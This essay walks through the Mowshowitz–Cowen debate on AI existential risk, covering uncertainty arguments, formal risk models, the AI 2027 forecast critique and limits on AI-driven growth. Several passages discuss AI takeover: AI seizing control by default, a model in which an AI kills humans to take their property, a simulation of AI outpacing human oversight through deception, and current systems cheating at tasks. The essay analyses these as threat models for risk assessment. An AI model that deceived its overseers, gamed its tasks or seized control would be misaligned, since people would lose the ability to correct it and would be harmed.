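# Zvi Mowshowitz's replies to Tyler Cowen on AI risk, 2023 to 2025

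## Does radical uncertainty count against worrying about AI?

Since March 2023 the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has written a series of replies to the economist Tyler Cowen about existential risk from artificial intelligence, the risk that AI will cause humanity to die out or permanently lose its future. Cowen holds that AI development should go ahead and that forecasts of extinction rest on weak grounds. Mowshowitz holds that AI well beyond human ability would by default take control of the future away from people, and that preventing this deserves a great deal of effort. They agree on most other questions of growth and regulation. Their first exchange was about whether people should worry less or more about a transformative technology if nobody can foresee what it will do.

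### Two bloggers who mostly agree

Cowen teaches economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He and his colleague Alex Tabarrok share the blog Marginal Revolution, where Cowen has posted nearly every day since 2003 (Fortune, 2026). He has also written columns for Bloomberg and the online magazine The Free Press, and he runs Emergent Ventures, a grant programme for people with unconventional projects.

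Mowshowitz publishes long weekly round-ups of AI news on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He likes to quote a text and answer it paragraph by paragraph, as he did with Cowen's post.

Neither man wrote much about AI risk before 2023. In an earlier forum post, *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, the poster complained that Cowen had said only that the topic made his head hurt, and that even Mowshowitz had written very few posts about it.

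In his March 2023 reply, Mowshowitz called his general outlook remarkably close to Cowen's. Both want more economic growth and less regulation, and both expect life to improve as material conditions do. Mowshowitz thinks American society now habitually blocks things like houses, clean energy projects and new medicines, and that this nearly always makes life worse. He thinks even the technologies that societies have managed to suppress were mostly good, with exceptions such as bioweapons. He considered the direct risks of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, fully acceptable, but he feared the systems that would come after it.

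### The book behind the argument

Mowshowitz reads Cowen's position on AI as an application of Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*. In a review, Hanson (2018), a fellow economist at George Mason, reduces the book to two claims, that we should care much more about people in the distant future and that promoting long-run growth is a robust way to do so. Econlib's reviewer explains that Cowen counts future utility as equal to present utility and defines wealth broadly enough to include leisure, a clean environment and human rights.

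Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in wealth. An economy that grows at 2% a year is about 7 times as large after a century and 52 times as large after two. At 1%, the multiples are under 3 and about 7. Cowen compares this growth to the Crusonia plant, an idea he took from the economist Frank Knight, whose fruit seeds more plants without end. Respect for rights limits what a society may do in pursuit of growth.

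In the book, Cowen also sees the future as a "froth" of unknown unknowns, according to a review by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), and thinks it is hopeless to trace the distant effects of small choices. His argument assumes that the effects of growth are large enough to stand out despite this uncertainty. Applied to AI, this gives a rough version of Cowen's view, which is that nobody can steer the far future in detail, that more growth is the best anyone can do for it, and that AI promises growth.

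When it comes to ordinary policy, Mowshowitz accepts much of Cowen's argument from uncertainty, as long as human wants and decisions keep shaping what happens. He thinks they would no longer do so if AI became powerful enough.

Zero discounting can support caution as well as speed. If later generations count in full, extinction loses all the benefits that growth would have brought them. Suppose, for illustration, that a technology raises the value of the whole future by a fraction g, adds a probability q of extinction, and that extinction has a value of zero. The technology raises expected value when (1 − q)(1 + g) > 1, or q < g/(1 + g). A technology that doubles the value of the future would therefore justify a risk of almost 50%. But if the same technology could arrive safely ten years later, rushing gains only those ten years out of a very long future, which justifies almost no added risk.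 So the book's principles favour speed only if the risk is tiny or waiting would not reduce it. Cowen later argued that both are true.

### Cowen's post of March 2023

Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on 27 March 2023. He begins by saying that during the lifetimes of most living Americans, the United States has dominated much of the world and kept its citizens physically safe, and there has been no truly radical technological change. These Americans have therefore lived in a bubble "outside of history". He writes that AI is about to end this technological stability, and that the wars and tensions around Ukraine and Taiwan may end the political stability. He thinks hardly anyone is ready for this, and he regards most reactions to AI, both hopeful and gloomy, as ways of coping.

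Cowen then turns to precedents, starting with the printing press. It enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao and had some part in Europe's wars of religion. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. Nobody at the time had any real idea of what it would bring, and he says the same of fossil fuels and fire. In his view, people can imperfectly foresee the short-term effects of such inventions, but not the medium- or long-term effects.

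Cowen calls his stance radical agnosticism. He argues that because nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of a transformative technology, every specific scenario is unlikely. He considers extinction through AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work) a "distant possibility", like every other future anyone can describe. He does not say the risk is zero, and he supports work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. He has paid for some of this work through Emergent Ventures.

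Cowen then explains why people who disagree with him are pessimistic. Destroying is easier than creating, he argues, so it is easier to describe how the world could be destroyed than how a changed world would work. The longer someone reasons about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they become. This argument deserves more respect than it usually gets, because if long armchair reasoning tends to end in pessimism whether the true risk is 1% or 50%, that pessimism is poor evidence about which figure is right.

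Cowen argues that "we should take the plunge" with AI despite radical uncertainty. He anticipates the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land, and answers that we don't have the option of staying on the ground. He thinks the calm period will end with or without AI, so people face radical uncertainty either way and may as well gain cheap intelligence, help against other dangers, and a longer American lead over China. He adds that a civilisation that turns away from more intelligence may already be in trouble.

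The post therefore contains two separate arguments. The first is that no particular disaster is likely. The second is that going ahead and holding back both have unknown outcomes, but going ahead has visible benefits. I think the second argument is better, since it could hold even if the estimated risk were fairly high.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz answered Cowen line by line within three days. By 30 March, the blog post *AI risks* (2023) had listed Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander as opposing Cowen, and the economist Noah Smith as broadly on Cowen's side.

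Mowshowitz's central claim is that if people build something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself, it will by default gain control of the future. He argues that somebody will give such a system a goal, because people give tools goals, and programmers were already turning GPT models into agents that act on their own. For almost any ambitious, open-ended goal, the most reliable way to succeed is to take control, if the system is able to. The system would then shape the world to suit its goal, and human survival would depend on whether that goal happened to include it.

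Mowshowitz insists that this is not a specific scenario in Cowen's sense. He argues that the conclusion holds without most of the details, such as whether the system improves its own design or whether it acts suddenly or gradually. Similarly, he argues, anyone could predict the outcome of a meeting between humanity and a vastly more advanced, indifferent alien civilisation without knowing the aliens' weapons. He finds some narrower stories plausible, including one in which an AI wins before anyone notices a conflict, but his worry does not depend on them.

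Mowshowitz disputes Cowen's history on the same ground. He argues that an observer of early fire could have predicted that humans would harness more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals value. An observer of early industry could have predicted that those who mastered it would dominate the globe. Both forecasts are vague but correct and important, though he makes them in hindsight. He guesses that many people in 1440 made good broad predictions about printing, but names none of them. He does establish that a forecast can leave out nearly everything and still cover what matters most.

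Cowen also relies on broad forecasts. He predicts that AI will upset most settled arrangements and that the good will considerably outweigh the bad. The first prediction has held up well. In September 2026 his co-blogger Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, reported the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's judgement that the Singularity, the runaway phase of AI progress, had already begun. If Cowen can foresee that much, he cannot rule out equally broad forecasts merely because they are gloomy.

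Mowshowitz responds to the charge of pessimistic bias by saying that he almost never hears anyone reason from the ease of destruction. He argues that creation has beaten destruction so far because human intelligence has guided events, which he expects to change. This answers Cowen's account of what people worried about AI believe, but it doesn't fully address the suspicion that their method would lead to pessimism in any case.

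Mowshowitz would not board a plane with even a 90% chance of landing safely. If told that everyone must fly eventually, he would work on aircraft safety first. The analogy then depends on whether time on the ground makes the plane safer. Cowen doubts it, and three days after his post he added that people cannot do much more for safety until they see more of AI's progress.

At the end of the reply Mowshowitz names five disagreements:

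1. He gives particular scenarios of rapid AI catastrophe a much higher probability than Cowen does.
2. He thinks that most of the remaining outcomes, once AI is powerful enough, are also catastrophic, whereas Cowen presumes that things mostly work out.
3. He believes that people can make useful predictions beyond the short term, and Cowen does not.
4. He rejects Cowen's claim that nobody can stop AI or strike a deal with China, a claim Cowen largely kept to in 2026, when he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could significantly slow AI.
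5. He doubts that recent decades were as calm as Cowen says, or that the end of the calm would be bad enough to justify a substantial risk of ruin.

### Counting scenarios

The second item on the list matters most, as a toy example shows. Suppose exactly one of 100 possible futures will happen, and each has a probability of 1%. If 30 of them are catastrophic, the risk of catastrophe is 30 × 1% = 30%. Cowen's premise that every scenario is a distant possibility is true here, but his reassurance does not follow, because the probabilities of many unlikely scenarios can add up to a large risk.

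The example does not show that the risk is high, either, because uncertainty does not determine how large the risk is. It is 1% if one of the hundred futures is catastrophic and 90% if ninety are.

Listing more futures doesn't fix this either, because the calculated risk depends on which futures are subdivided, even though nothing in the world has changed. Splitting each of the 70 safe futures into ten variants and weighting everything on the new list equally lowers the risk to 30 out of 730, about 4%. Splitting the 30 catastrophic ones instead raises it to 300 out of 370, about 81%.

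Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a similar point in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The safe uncertainty fallacy is his name for reasoning from "we cannot know what will happen" to "it will probably be fine". He asks the reader to picture a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists, in need of uranium, or long dead. Someone could list a hundred such possibilities, with "they kill everyone" as only one of them, but it would be absurd to conclude that the chance of them killing everyone is 1%.

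Alexander also considers whether Cowen is relying on a base rate. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander counters that about a dozen times, a more intelligent human-like species has succeeded another and the older one has disappeared, which suggests a risk near 100%. His prehistory is debatable, since some of those species evolved into their successors. But his objection holds as long as the rival comparison is at least as reasonable as the first, because someone then has to argue for one over the other.

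Alexander's own estimate was 33%, which he reached by thinking about AI in particular, and he challenged Cowen to say what number "distant possibility" stood for. He was less careful when he added that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%. That rule has the defect he had just exposed. It gives extinction a probability of one half if the options are that humanity survives or dies out, but one third if the options are that humanity dies out, survives in misery or flourishes, and all three are treated as equally likely.

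### Cowen's answer

Cowen responded on 30 March in *Thursday assorted links* (2023), calling Alexander's account a "gross misrepresentation". He wrote that Alexander had ignored China, historical reasoning, Friedrich Hayek, Knightian uncertainty and the point that AI was happening anyway. Hayek argued that the knowledge in a society is too dispersed for any one mind to plan its future. Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which nobody can attach a probability, unlike the measurable risk of a dice throw. Cowen added that the people worried about AI needed to learn to handle many more kinds of argument.

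Cowen's complaint was fair. "Therefore, it'll be fine" is Scott Alexander's phrase, and Cowen's case for going ahead with AI relies heavily on there being no safe alternative, which Alexander did not address.

But Knightian uncertainty also creates problems for Cowen's own argument. If nobody can attach probabilities to the futures of AI, then nobody can call extinction "distant" or every scenario "pretty unlikely", because those are rough probabilities. The best-known rule for choosing without probabilities is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and that rule doesn't tend to favour pressing ahead. Cowen could reply that the worst outcome is equally terrible either way, since holding back could still lead to war or to somebody else's dangerous AI. The rule would then favour neither option, and the choice would depend on whether holding back makes people any safer, which is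 a question about AI and politics that an appeal to ignorance cannot answer.

Alexander replied once more, as he noted in *Open Thread 270*. By then, part of the dispute was about whether he had misread the original post.

### Is takeover really the default?

Besides showing that Cowen's inference fails, Mowshowitz needs a reason to think that a large share of possible futures are catastrophic. His claim about more intelligent systems is meant to provide one. For that claim to hold, AI must far surpass people, some systems must pursue open-ended goals and be able to take control, and what they want must leave no room for humanity. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts doubters along much the same lines, with labels such as "Fizzlers" for those who expect AI to stall, "How-skeptics" for those who doubt that it could take over and "Why-skeptics" for those who doubt that it would want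 to.

So the claim depends on more assumptions than Mowshowitz suggests. Leaving out how a takeover happens removes many of them, but these four remain. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, there would be a 41% chance that all four hold. At 50% each, the chance would be 6%. Neither probability is negligible, but only the first is high enough to resemble a default outcome.

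One of Mowshowitz's supporting arguments is weak. He says that under true agnosticism one should consider all possible arrangements of matter, or all possible minds, and that most of them contain nothing people value. This is scenario counting again, used to reach the opposite conclusion. Developers train an AI on human writing and select for behaviour they like, rather than drawing it at random from the space of possible minds, and the dispute is about how well that selection works.

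The comparison with other species is stronger. Humans came to dominate animals without being particularly hostile to them, and gorillas now survive where people let them. But unlike gorillas, which had no influence on human motives, engineers help shape the motives of AI systems, so the part about values is the least settled of the four.

Alexander set out the evidence on that part in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 list of his forecasts. He was worried that human-like values are a tiny fraction of possible values and that many current systems already cheat at their tasks. But he also found reasons for hope. Language models have turned out friendlier than he might have feared, and they clearly understand what people value. Experiments also suggest that "good" and "evil" are broad directions inside a model, so training it on some good behaviour may improve its other behaviour too.

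He gives a 50% chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop would want to eliminate humanity if companies did only what normal commercial incentives encourage, and a 20% chance given the safety effort companies actually make. These estimates partly support Mowshowitz because they imply that disaster is about as likely as not without a special effort to prevent it, and that such an effort makes it much less likely.

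The lower figure, 20%, also covers only the part of existential risk in which humanity is eliminated. If humanity survives, Alexander sees a 30% chance that its potential is permanently curtailed in some other way, such as under a dictatorship. His estimates imply a total existential risk of 44%, which is 20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%.

Others have moved in the opposite direction from Alexander's headline number. Smith, who had sided with Cowen in 2023, wrote in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* that he was much more worried about catastrophe than he had been three years earlier. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Cowen's scepticism about prediction would lead one to expect estimates to differ this much among people who know the subject, but the disagreement does not support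 treating the risk as remote.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers admits to much the same uncertainty as Cowen but draws a different conclusion from it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that he does not know how worried to be, and that because the stakes are so high, he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He estimates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This calculation relies on a guess at how far research could lower the risk, not on an estimate of the risk itself.

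## Does the case for AI risk need a formal model?

In May 2023 Cowen questioned the quality of the case for AI risk on EconTalk, the economist Russ Roberts's podcast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to kill everyone, had been a guest shortly before. The forum post *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes Cowen's remarks. He said he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI would end the world, and as far as he could tell, some 20 years of serious discussion had not produced one. He invited people worried about AI to join "the discourse of science" by showing their models, so that everyone could argue about the assumptions.

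Cowen asked for a formal model partly for political reasons. The episode summary he posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) describes people worried about AI as too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

### What Cowen was asking for

A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions, usually mathematical, that lead to a conclusion and that other people can test. Economists have good reasons to want one, since a critic can change one assumption at a time and see whether the conclusion still follows. In prose, a writer can change the meaning of a word like "power" halfway through an argument, and readers can be alarmed without knowing which premise alarmed them. Mowshowitz's claim that AI takes control by default rests on at least four separate conditions, and he would have had to list them if he had written it as a model.

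Cowen also wants models of AI risk to be tested against data, as models of Covid and climate change are. He said nobody has to like those models, but people can look at them and make up their minds. Predictions of extinction are much harder to test. An epidemiologist can compare a forecast of infections with next month's count, but researchers can test only parts of the argument about AI, for example by measuring how often current systems deceive their overseers.

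One reader of the challenge asked what model could have shown, ten million years ago, that the descendants of chimpanzee-like apes would threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The apes lived on another continent, a sloth could have crushed one, and there was no trend in sloth deaths to extrapolate. A warning would still have been correct. But many false warnings would have seemed just as plausible, which is why Cowen wants data.

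Cowen's demand for a formal model is hard to reconcile with his radical agnosticism, under which no model of AI's longer-term effects could satisfy him. Another reader made this point from the opposite side, calling any mathematics at this stage a "pretense of knowledge". The phrase is from Hayek, whom Cowen had cited against Scott Alexander. Cowen can reply that this is a problem for people worried about AI, because they are the ones who claim to foresee something.

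### Is the demand one-sided?

Mowshowitz's term for requests of this kind is "isolated demands for rigor", meaning strict standards for only one side of an argument. In *AI #12*, his weekly post of mid-May 2023, he warned that calls for Knightian uncertainty can hide such demands. He was discussing how people should report probabilities, and he agreed that they should allow for unknown unknowns. His own contribution that month was more essays. *AI #14* mentions four on the probability of doom, among them *The Crux List* and *To Predict What Happens, Ask What Happens*, which he had entered in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cowen had complained on EconTalk about very long online pieces that pile up arguments and raise anxiety.

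The charge of one-sidedness is partly fair. Cowen had no formal model behind his own hopeful forecasts of March 2023. No one has a data-tested mathematical model of whether China will invade Taiwan either, but governments prepare for an invasion using war games and expert judgement, and Cowen does not tell them to ignore the risk until someone has such a model.

Cowen's best defence is that the burden of proof falls on people who want the state to restrict something. That is a reasonable rule for licensing AI companies, and under it cheaper measures such as alignment research need less proof. But the rule only determines who has to persuade whom, and is not evidence about the size of the risk.

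### Carlsmith's six steps

Taken literally, Cowen's claim was already wrong. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had published a long report that breaks the risk into six steps and gives each a probability, on the condition that the earlier ones hold:

1. By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand strategy and outperform humans at important tasks (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
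3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives a risk of about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His method makes it easy to see which steps people disagree about. For example, someone who puts steps 3 and 5 at 80% each and accepts his other numbers gets about 21%. But all six numbers are Carlsmith's judgements, and the same arithmetic would work with an optimist's numbers.

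A commenter on the forum post doubted that Cowen would like this model. The commenter also doubted that AI risk should be modeled as a chain of steps that must all hold, since other routes to catastrophe would add to the total risk. Another reader thought Cowen wanted something closer to economics, in which AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AIs themselves respond to incentives and the catastrophe either emerges or doesn't.

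### A market in which one trader can kill the others

In 2024 an AI safety researcher took up the challenge with a model based on a textbook exchange economy. Each consumer owns some goods, always prefers more of every good, and trades at prices that balance supply and demand. The researcher then makes one consumer a superintelligent AI and gives it an extra choice, k. If k = 0, it trades like everyone else and can spend the value of its own goods. If k = 1, it kills the other consumers and can spend the value of everybody's goods.

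In an economic model where an AI can kill everyone and take their property, there is always an equilibrium in which it does, and no other equilibrium leaves it better off. The proof is short, because an AI that owns everything cannot do better by trading. The author admits that adding this choice to the model feels almost like cheating. Ordinary economic models assume away murder and theft, so economists who expect trade to keep a powerful AI peaceful may be relying on that assumption without noticing.

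The author also assumes that killing is free and certain to succeed, and that the AI places no value on people. A small change shows how much depends on this. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the AI attacks only when

p × U(everything) + (1 − p) × U(failure) > U(trade),

where U is how much it values each outcome. A low p, a heavy penalty for failure or generous gains from trade can each reverse the result. One commenter added that the model has no production, so living humans can't make anything that the AI might want. The model therefore moves the argument to whether AI could win and what it would want, which is where Mowshowitz and his critics already were.

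A third attempt was a simple computer simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI becomes better at deceiving humans than they are at overseeing it. Its builder sent it to Cowen and reported that they both thought it was cool but not actual evidence. Meanwhile, a user of the prediction site Manifold had opened a market on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by 15 October 2023 that someone had developed an actual mathematical model of the risk. Cowen was still calling for formal modelling in June 2025.

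### How much is a 1% risk worth?

By then Charles Jones, a well-known growth economist at Stanford, had entered the discussion. He thought at first that the question was too open-ended for standard economics. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he treats extinction like any other risk of death, and he gives no weight to future generations in his main results.

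US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person (1% × $10 million). That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over two decades, it comes to more than 5% of GDP a year. Jones estimates that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

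The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and money may not remove much of it. Jones derives a formula for the share of income, s, that a society should spend:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year, V is about 180. Jones takes 1% for δ and 0.01 as a low value for η, which means that spending is very ineffective. Even then, the answer is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

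His fuller model has a baseline extinction risk of 1% over a decade. Half of that risk is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or more than a year and a half of output in total, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The large sum follows from the value that governments already place on a life.

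All the important inputs are assumptions. Jones puts the risk at 1%. He notes that AI researchers in a large survey gave higher median estimates, of 5% or 10% depending on the question, but the survey measured opinions rather than the risk itself. How much safety a trillion dollars would buy is even less certain. Jones therefore runs 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in about 33%, mostly where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

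By Jones's approximate test, it is best to spend nothing when the effectiveness of spending multiplied by the value of the lives at stake is below 1. The product is 3 in his baseline and shrinks in proportion to the risk, so with his other assumptions unchanged, spending stops being worthwhile at a risk of roughly 0.3%. Cowen can accept the whole model and spend nothing if his "distant possibility" means one in a thousand, but if it means one in fifty, the best spending is 23.2% of GDP. In *AI #12* Mowshowitz called a 2% risk really good odds, because he thinks the true figure is far higher. The model can't be used to determine which of them is right about the risk, but it does show that Cowen needs a very low estimate of the risk, or a very low opinion of safety research, to justify doing little.

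Jones also assumes, as Cowen does, that AI will arrive whatever anyone does, so his result supports safety spending but doesn't address a pause. Formal models may support either side, however. In an earlier paper, from 2024, Jones asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting in return for much faster growth. He found that if AI also reduces mortality, people may rationally accept a fairly large risk.

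### The errors in AI 2027

The next exchange was about a forecast that did have equations. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a team that included Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, describes a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. Its appendices model when the first "superhuman coder" will appear, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times faster and 30 times cheaper than a person.

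One version starts from the length of the tasks, measured in human working time, that AI systems can complete with an 80% success rate. The evaluation group METR had found that this length was doubling at a regular rate. The forecasters gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes d months, infinitely many doublings take d × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10d months. With a first doubling of four and a half months, AI would reach tasks of any length in under four years. This result follows almost entirely from the assumption that doubling times shrink, whatever the starting point.

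The physicist and blogger who writes as titotal took the model apart in June 2025. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* includes these objections:

- The forecasters had put no uncertainty on the 10% figure, although it was among the most influential in the model, or on the current task length.
- If the starting task length was fifteen nanoseconds, the model still gave a 5.8% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025.
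- Run backwards, it implied that algorithmic progress was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters put the speed-up at 3% to 30%.
- A second version described a curve fitted to benchmark scores, but the code ignored the curve and used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

Cowen linked to the critique under the heading "Modeling errors in AI doom circles". He called it excellent and said it vindicated his claim that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling".

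Mowshowitz thought this was absurd. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, he argued that the system had just worked: the AI 2027 team published its reasoning and code, the able critic titotal found mistakes, and the team began fixing them. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote. He pointed out that titotal had planned to ignore the forecast until a video about it drew millions of views, so public attention had led to the review. He added that most claims about the future of AI, from any side, would turn out to rest on "I made it up" under far less scrutiny than this.

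He conceded that the model needed more uncertainty, that the speed-up calculation needed reworking and that parts of the second version were mostly guesswork. He would have preferred something simpler. But he thought the criticisms changed the estimate of when AI might automate its own research without refuting the basic mechanism.

Lifland had checked a draft of the critique for factual errors, and he revised the model in response. The new version treated the 10% figure as uncertain, and its estimates were generally a year or two later. He acknowledged three mistakes, promised to correct a misleading graph and offered titotal a $500 bounty. Kokotajlo had separately moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication. titotal thought that the new model met some of the objections but that most still stood.

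### Would a journal have done better?

Readers of Mowshowitz's post disputed his account of peer review. They pointed out that referees read a paper before publication, whereas most people who will ever read *AI 2027* read it before it was corrected. Few of those people had the time or training to check the appendices, whose length alone made the forecast look authoritative. These critics also argued that an independent editor can insist on changes, while authors answering a blog post can choose which objections to answer, and that publishing in a journal doesn't prevent anyone from writing a public critique afterwards.

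This is a stronger case than Mowshowitz allowed. A competent referee would probably have asked why such an influential number had no error range, and might well have noticed that a published curve was not used in the calculation. But journals often take a year or more, and by then much of the forecast period would have passed. Economists face the same delay and usually respond by circulating drafts. Jones released his paper as "Version 0.5" after discussing it with colleagues and at a conference. The *AI 2027* team could have asked a critic like titotal to review the work before publication, which would have taken a few weeks.

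The episode gives less support to Cowen's other demand. Critics could find these errors because the team had written a formal model and released the code, as he had asked people to do. The errors also concerned when AI would become able to automate research, and a later date makes the resulting systems safer only by giving people more time to prepare.

Mowshowitz and titotal also disagreed about how useful a flawed forecast is. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on shoddy toy models and declined to offer an alternative, for fear of encouraging more overconfidence. Mowshowitz replied that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a rough probability with stated reasons is better than a hunch. *The practical value of flawed models* supports Mowshowitz's position but praises titotal's technical work.

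A rough forecast can still mislead in a predictable direction. Mowshowitz said the uncertainty missing from the forecast meant that superhuman coders might come much later or even sooner. One of his readers noticed that a forecast made in 2025 for 2027 can be at most two years too late but decades too early. Someone planning a career around the published date would have had good reason to add a few years to it.

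## How much can more intelligence speed up economic growth?

The date when AI automates research matters less if the extra intelligence achieves little. Cowen expects something like this, at least for the first few decades. He thinks AI models are already brilliant and will keep improving, but that the economy will benefit slowly because so much else limits it. If intelligence has sharply diminishing returns, explosive growth is unlikely. A rapid AI takeover is also unlikely in that case, because Mowshowitz's claim that more intelligent systems end up in control assumes that intelligence can achieve a lot. People in this debate argue about the speed of "take-off", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or in which its economic effects arrive.

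### The third Patel interview

In early 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his third interview with Cowen, and Mowshowitz wrote a running commentary on it. Cowen recommended the commentary in Marginal Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz covers my podcast with Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), calling it "very long, very detailed, and very good".

Mowshowitz saw the interview as three conversations. He mostly agreed with the first, about the great economists, and had few objections to the second, about a world in which AI stalls near human ability and remains a tool. In the third, about existential risk and AI far more capable than people, he thought Cowen kept assuming that the world would stay normal.

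Mowshowitz's main evidence was that Cowen's views seemed to contradict each other. Cowen said that existential risk was among the things people should think about most, and that safety would require a hegemon, a dominant power able to keep AI under control. Mowshowitz inferred that the AI that secured this dominance would have to be powerful enough to determine the future. Yet Cowen thought it implausible that the economy could grow 10% a year for decades. Mowshowitz also thought this unlikely, but only because he expected growth that fast to accelerate further unless it hit a hard limit or ended in catastrophe.

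Cowen also expected AI systems to trade with one another in their own markets, perhaps with their own currencies. Mowshowitz asked him to "solve for the equilibrium", a favourite phrase of Cowen's, and say what happens to people if they hand more and more of the economy to self-interested AI systems that compete for resources. Mowshowitz decided to read most of Cowen's remarks on AI as if Cowen were assuming, without saying so, that AI at least partly fizzles. He thought most of them were excellent when read that way.

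The contradiction is less complete than Mowshowitz suggests. Nuclear weapons changed which countries could dominate others but did little for growth, and AI could do the same. But this defence weakens Cowen's case, because it means that slow growth is not good evidence of low risk.

### Cost disease

Patel pressed the point in a fourth interview, which he recorded at a conference in 2024 and published in January 2025. He asked why AI would not bring growth of 20% a year or more. Cowen first cited cost disease, the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take a rising share of spending and so hold back the whole economy.

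The classic example is a string quartet. Four musicians take as long to play a Beethoven piece as they did two centuries ago, but their employers have to match the wages they could earn in industries where productivity has risen sharply. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying such services anyway, sectors with slow productivity growth become a larger share of the economy and lower the average growth rate more.

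Suppose people always consume loaves and haircuts in equal numbers, and that each takes one hour of work, so a pair takes two hours. If bakers become ten times as productive, a pair takes 1.1 hours, and the same workforce produces 1.82 times as many pairs (2 ÷ 1.1). Haircuts then take up 91% of all work instead of half. Even if loaves need no work, a pair still takes an hour, so output can at most double.

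Cowen told Patel that about half of the American economy resembles the haircuts. He guessed that government consumption is 18% of the economy, healthcare almost 20% and education 6% or 7%, and he added the nonprofit sector. That estimate is probably too high, since public schools fall under both government and education, and nonprofit hospitals under both nonprofits and healthcare, but his general point would hold with a lower figure. He expected it to take perhaps 30 years for organisations that fail to use AI to disappear and be replaced.

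Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. Barbers' wages rise because barbers could take other jobs, but AI could supply a thousand times as many workers to every barbershop as well as to Google. The ceiling in the example depends entirely on the assumption that AI can't help in the slow sector. If AI also halves the time a haircut takes, a pair needs only 0.6 hours, and output is 3.3 times its original level instead of 1.8 times.

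### Everything else that stays scarce

Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a more general rule. When one input to an economy becomes plentiful, the others limit output more tightly, so each further unit of the plentiful input is worth less. He listed several of these bottlenecks in the interview and set them out more fully in a 3 February post, *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025).

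One bottleneck is regulation. Even if AI produces good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, patients still have to wait for the Food and Drug Administration to approve the drugs. Other bottlenecks are energy, employees who hate AI, and organisations that are slow to change. Cowen's example of a slow organisation is a university's faculty senate. He also noted that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. He expects AI to spread faster, but more slowly than people in the industry believe.

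Cowen's most extreme version uses the O-ring model, in which, as he describes it, the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole group. In his version, once AI systems are good enough, the worst performers will be the humans who work with them, and further gains in machine intelligence will largely be wasted. This is stricter than the economist Michael Kremer's original model, in which every step of a process has to succeed. If a product needs ten steps and each works 90% of the time, 35% of the products come out right. If AI perfects nine of the steps and a human still does the tenth, 90% come out right. Output therefore rises to about 2.6 times its original level before the human becomes the limit.

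In his January 2025 reply to the interview, Mowshowitz called Cowen's reasoning the "Lump of Intelligence fallacy", after the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so new workers must take jobs from existing ones. Mowshowitz argued that Cowen treats the useful work for intelligence as fixed, when cheap intelligence would make many new uses worthwhile, including finding ways around the other bottlenecks.

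The label is somewhat unfair to Cowen. He relies only on diminishing returns when other inputs stay fixed, which is ordinary economics. But he has to show that those inputs will stay fixed for decades while vast numbers of clever workers try to increase or replace them.

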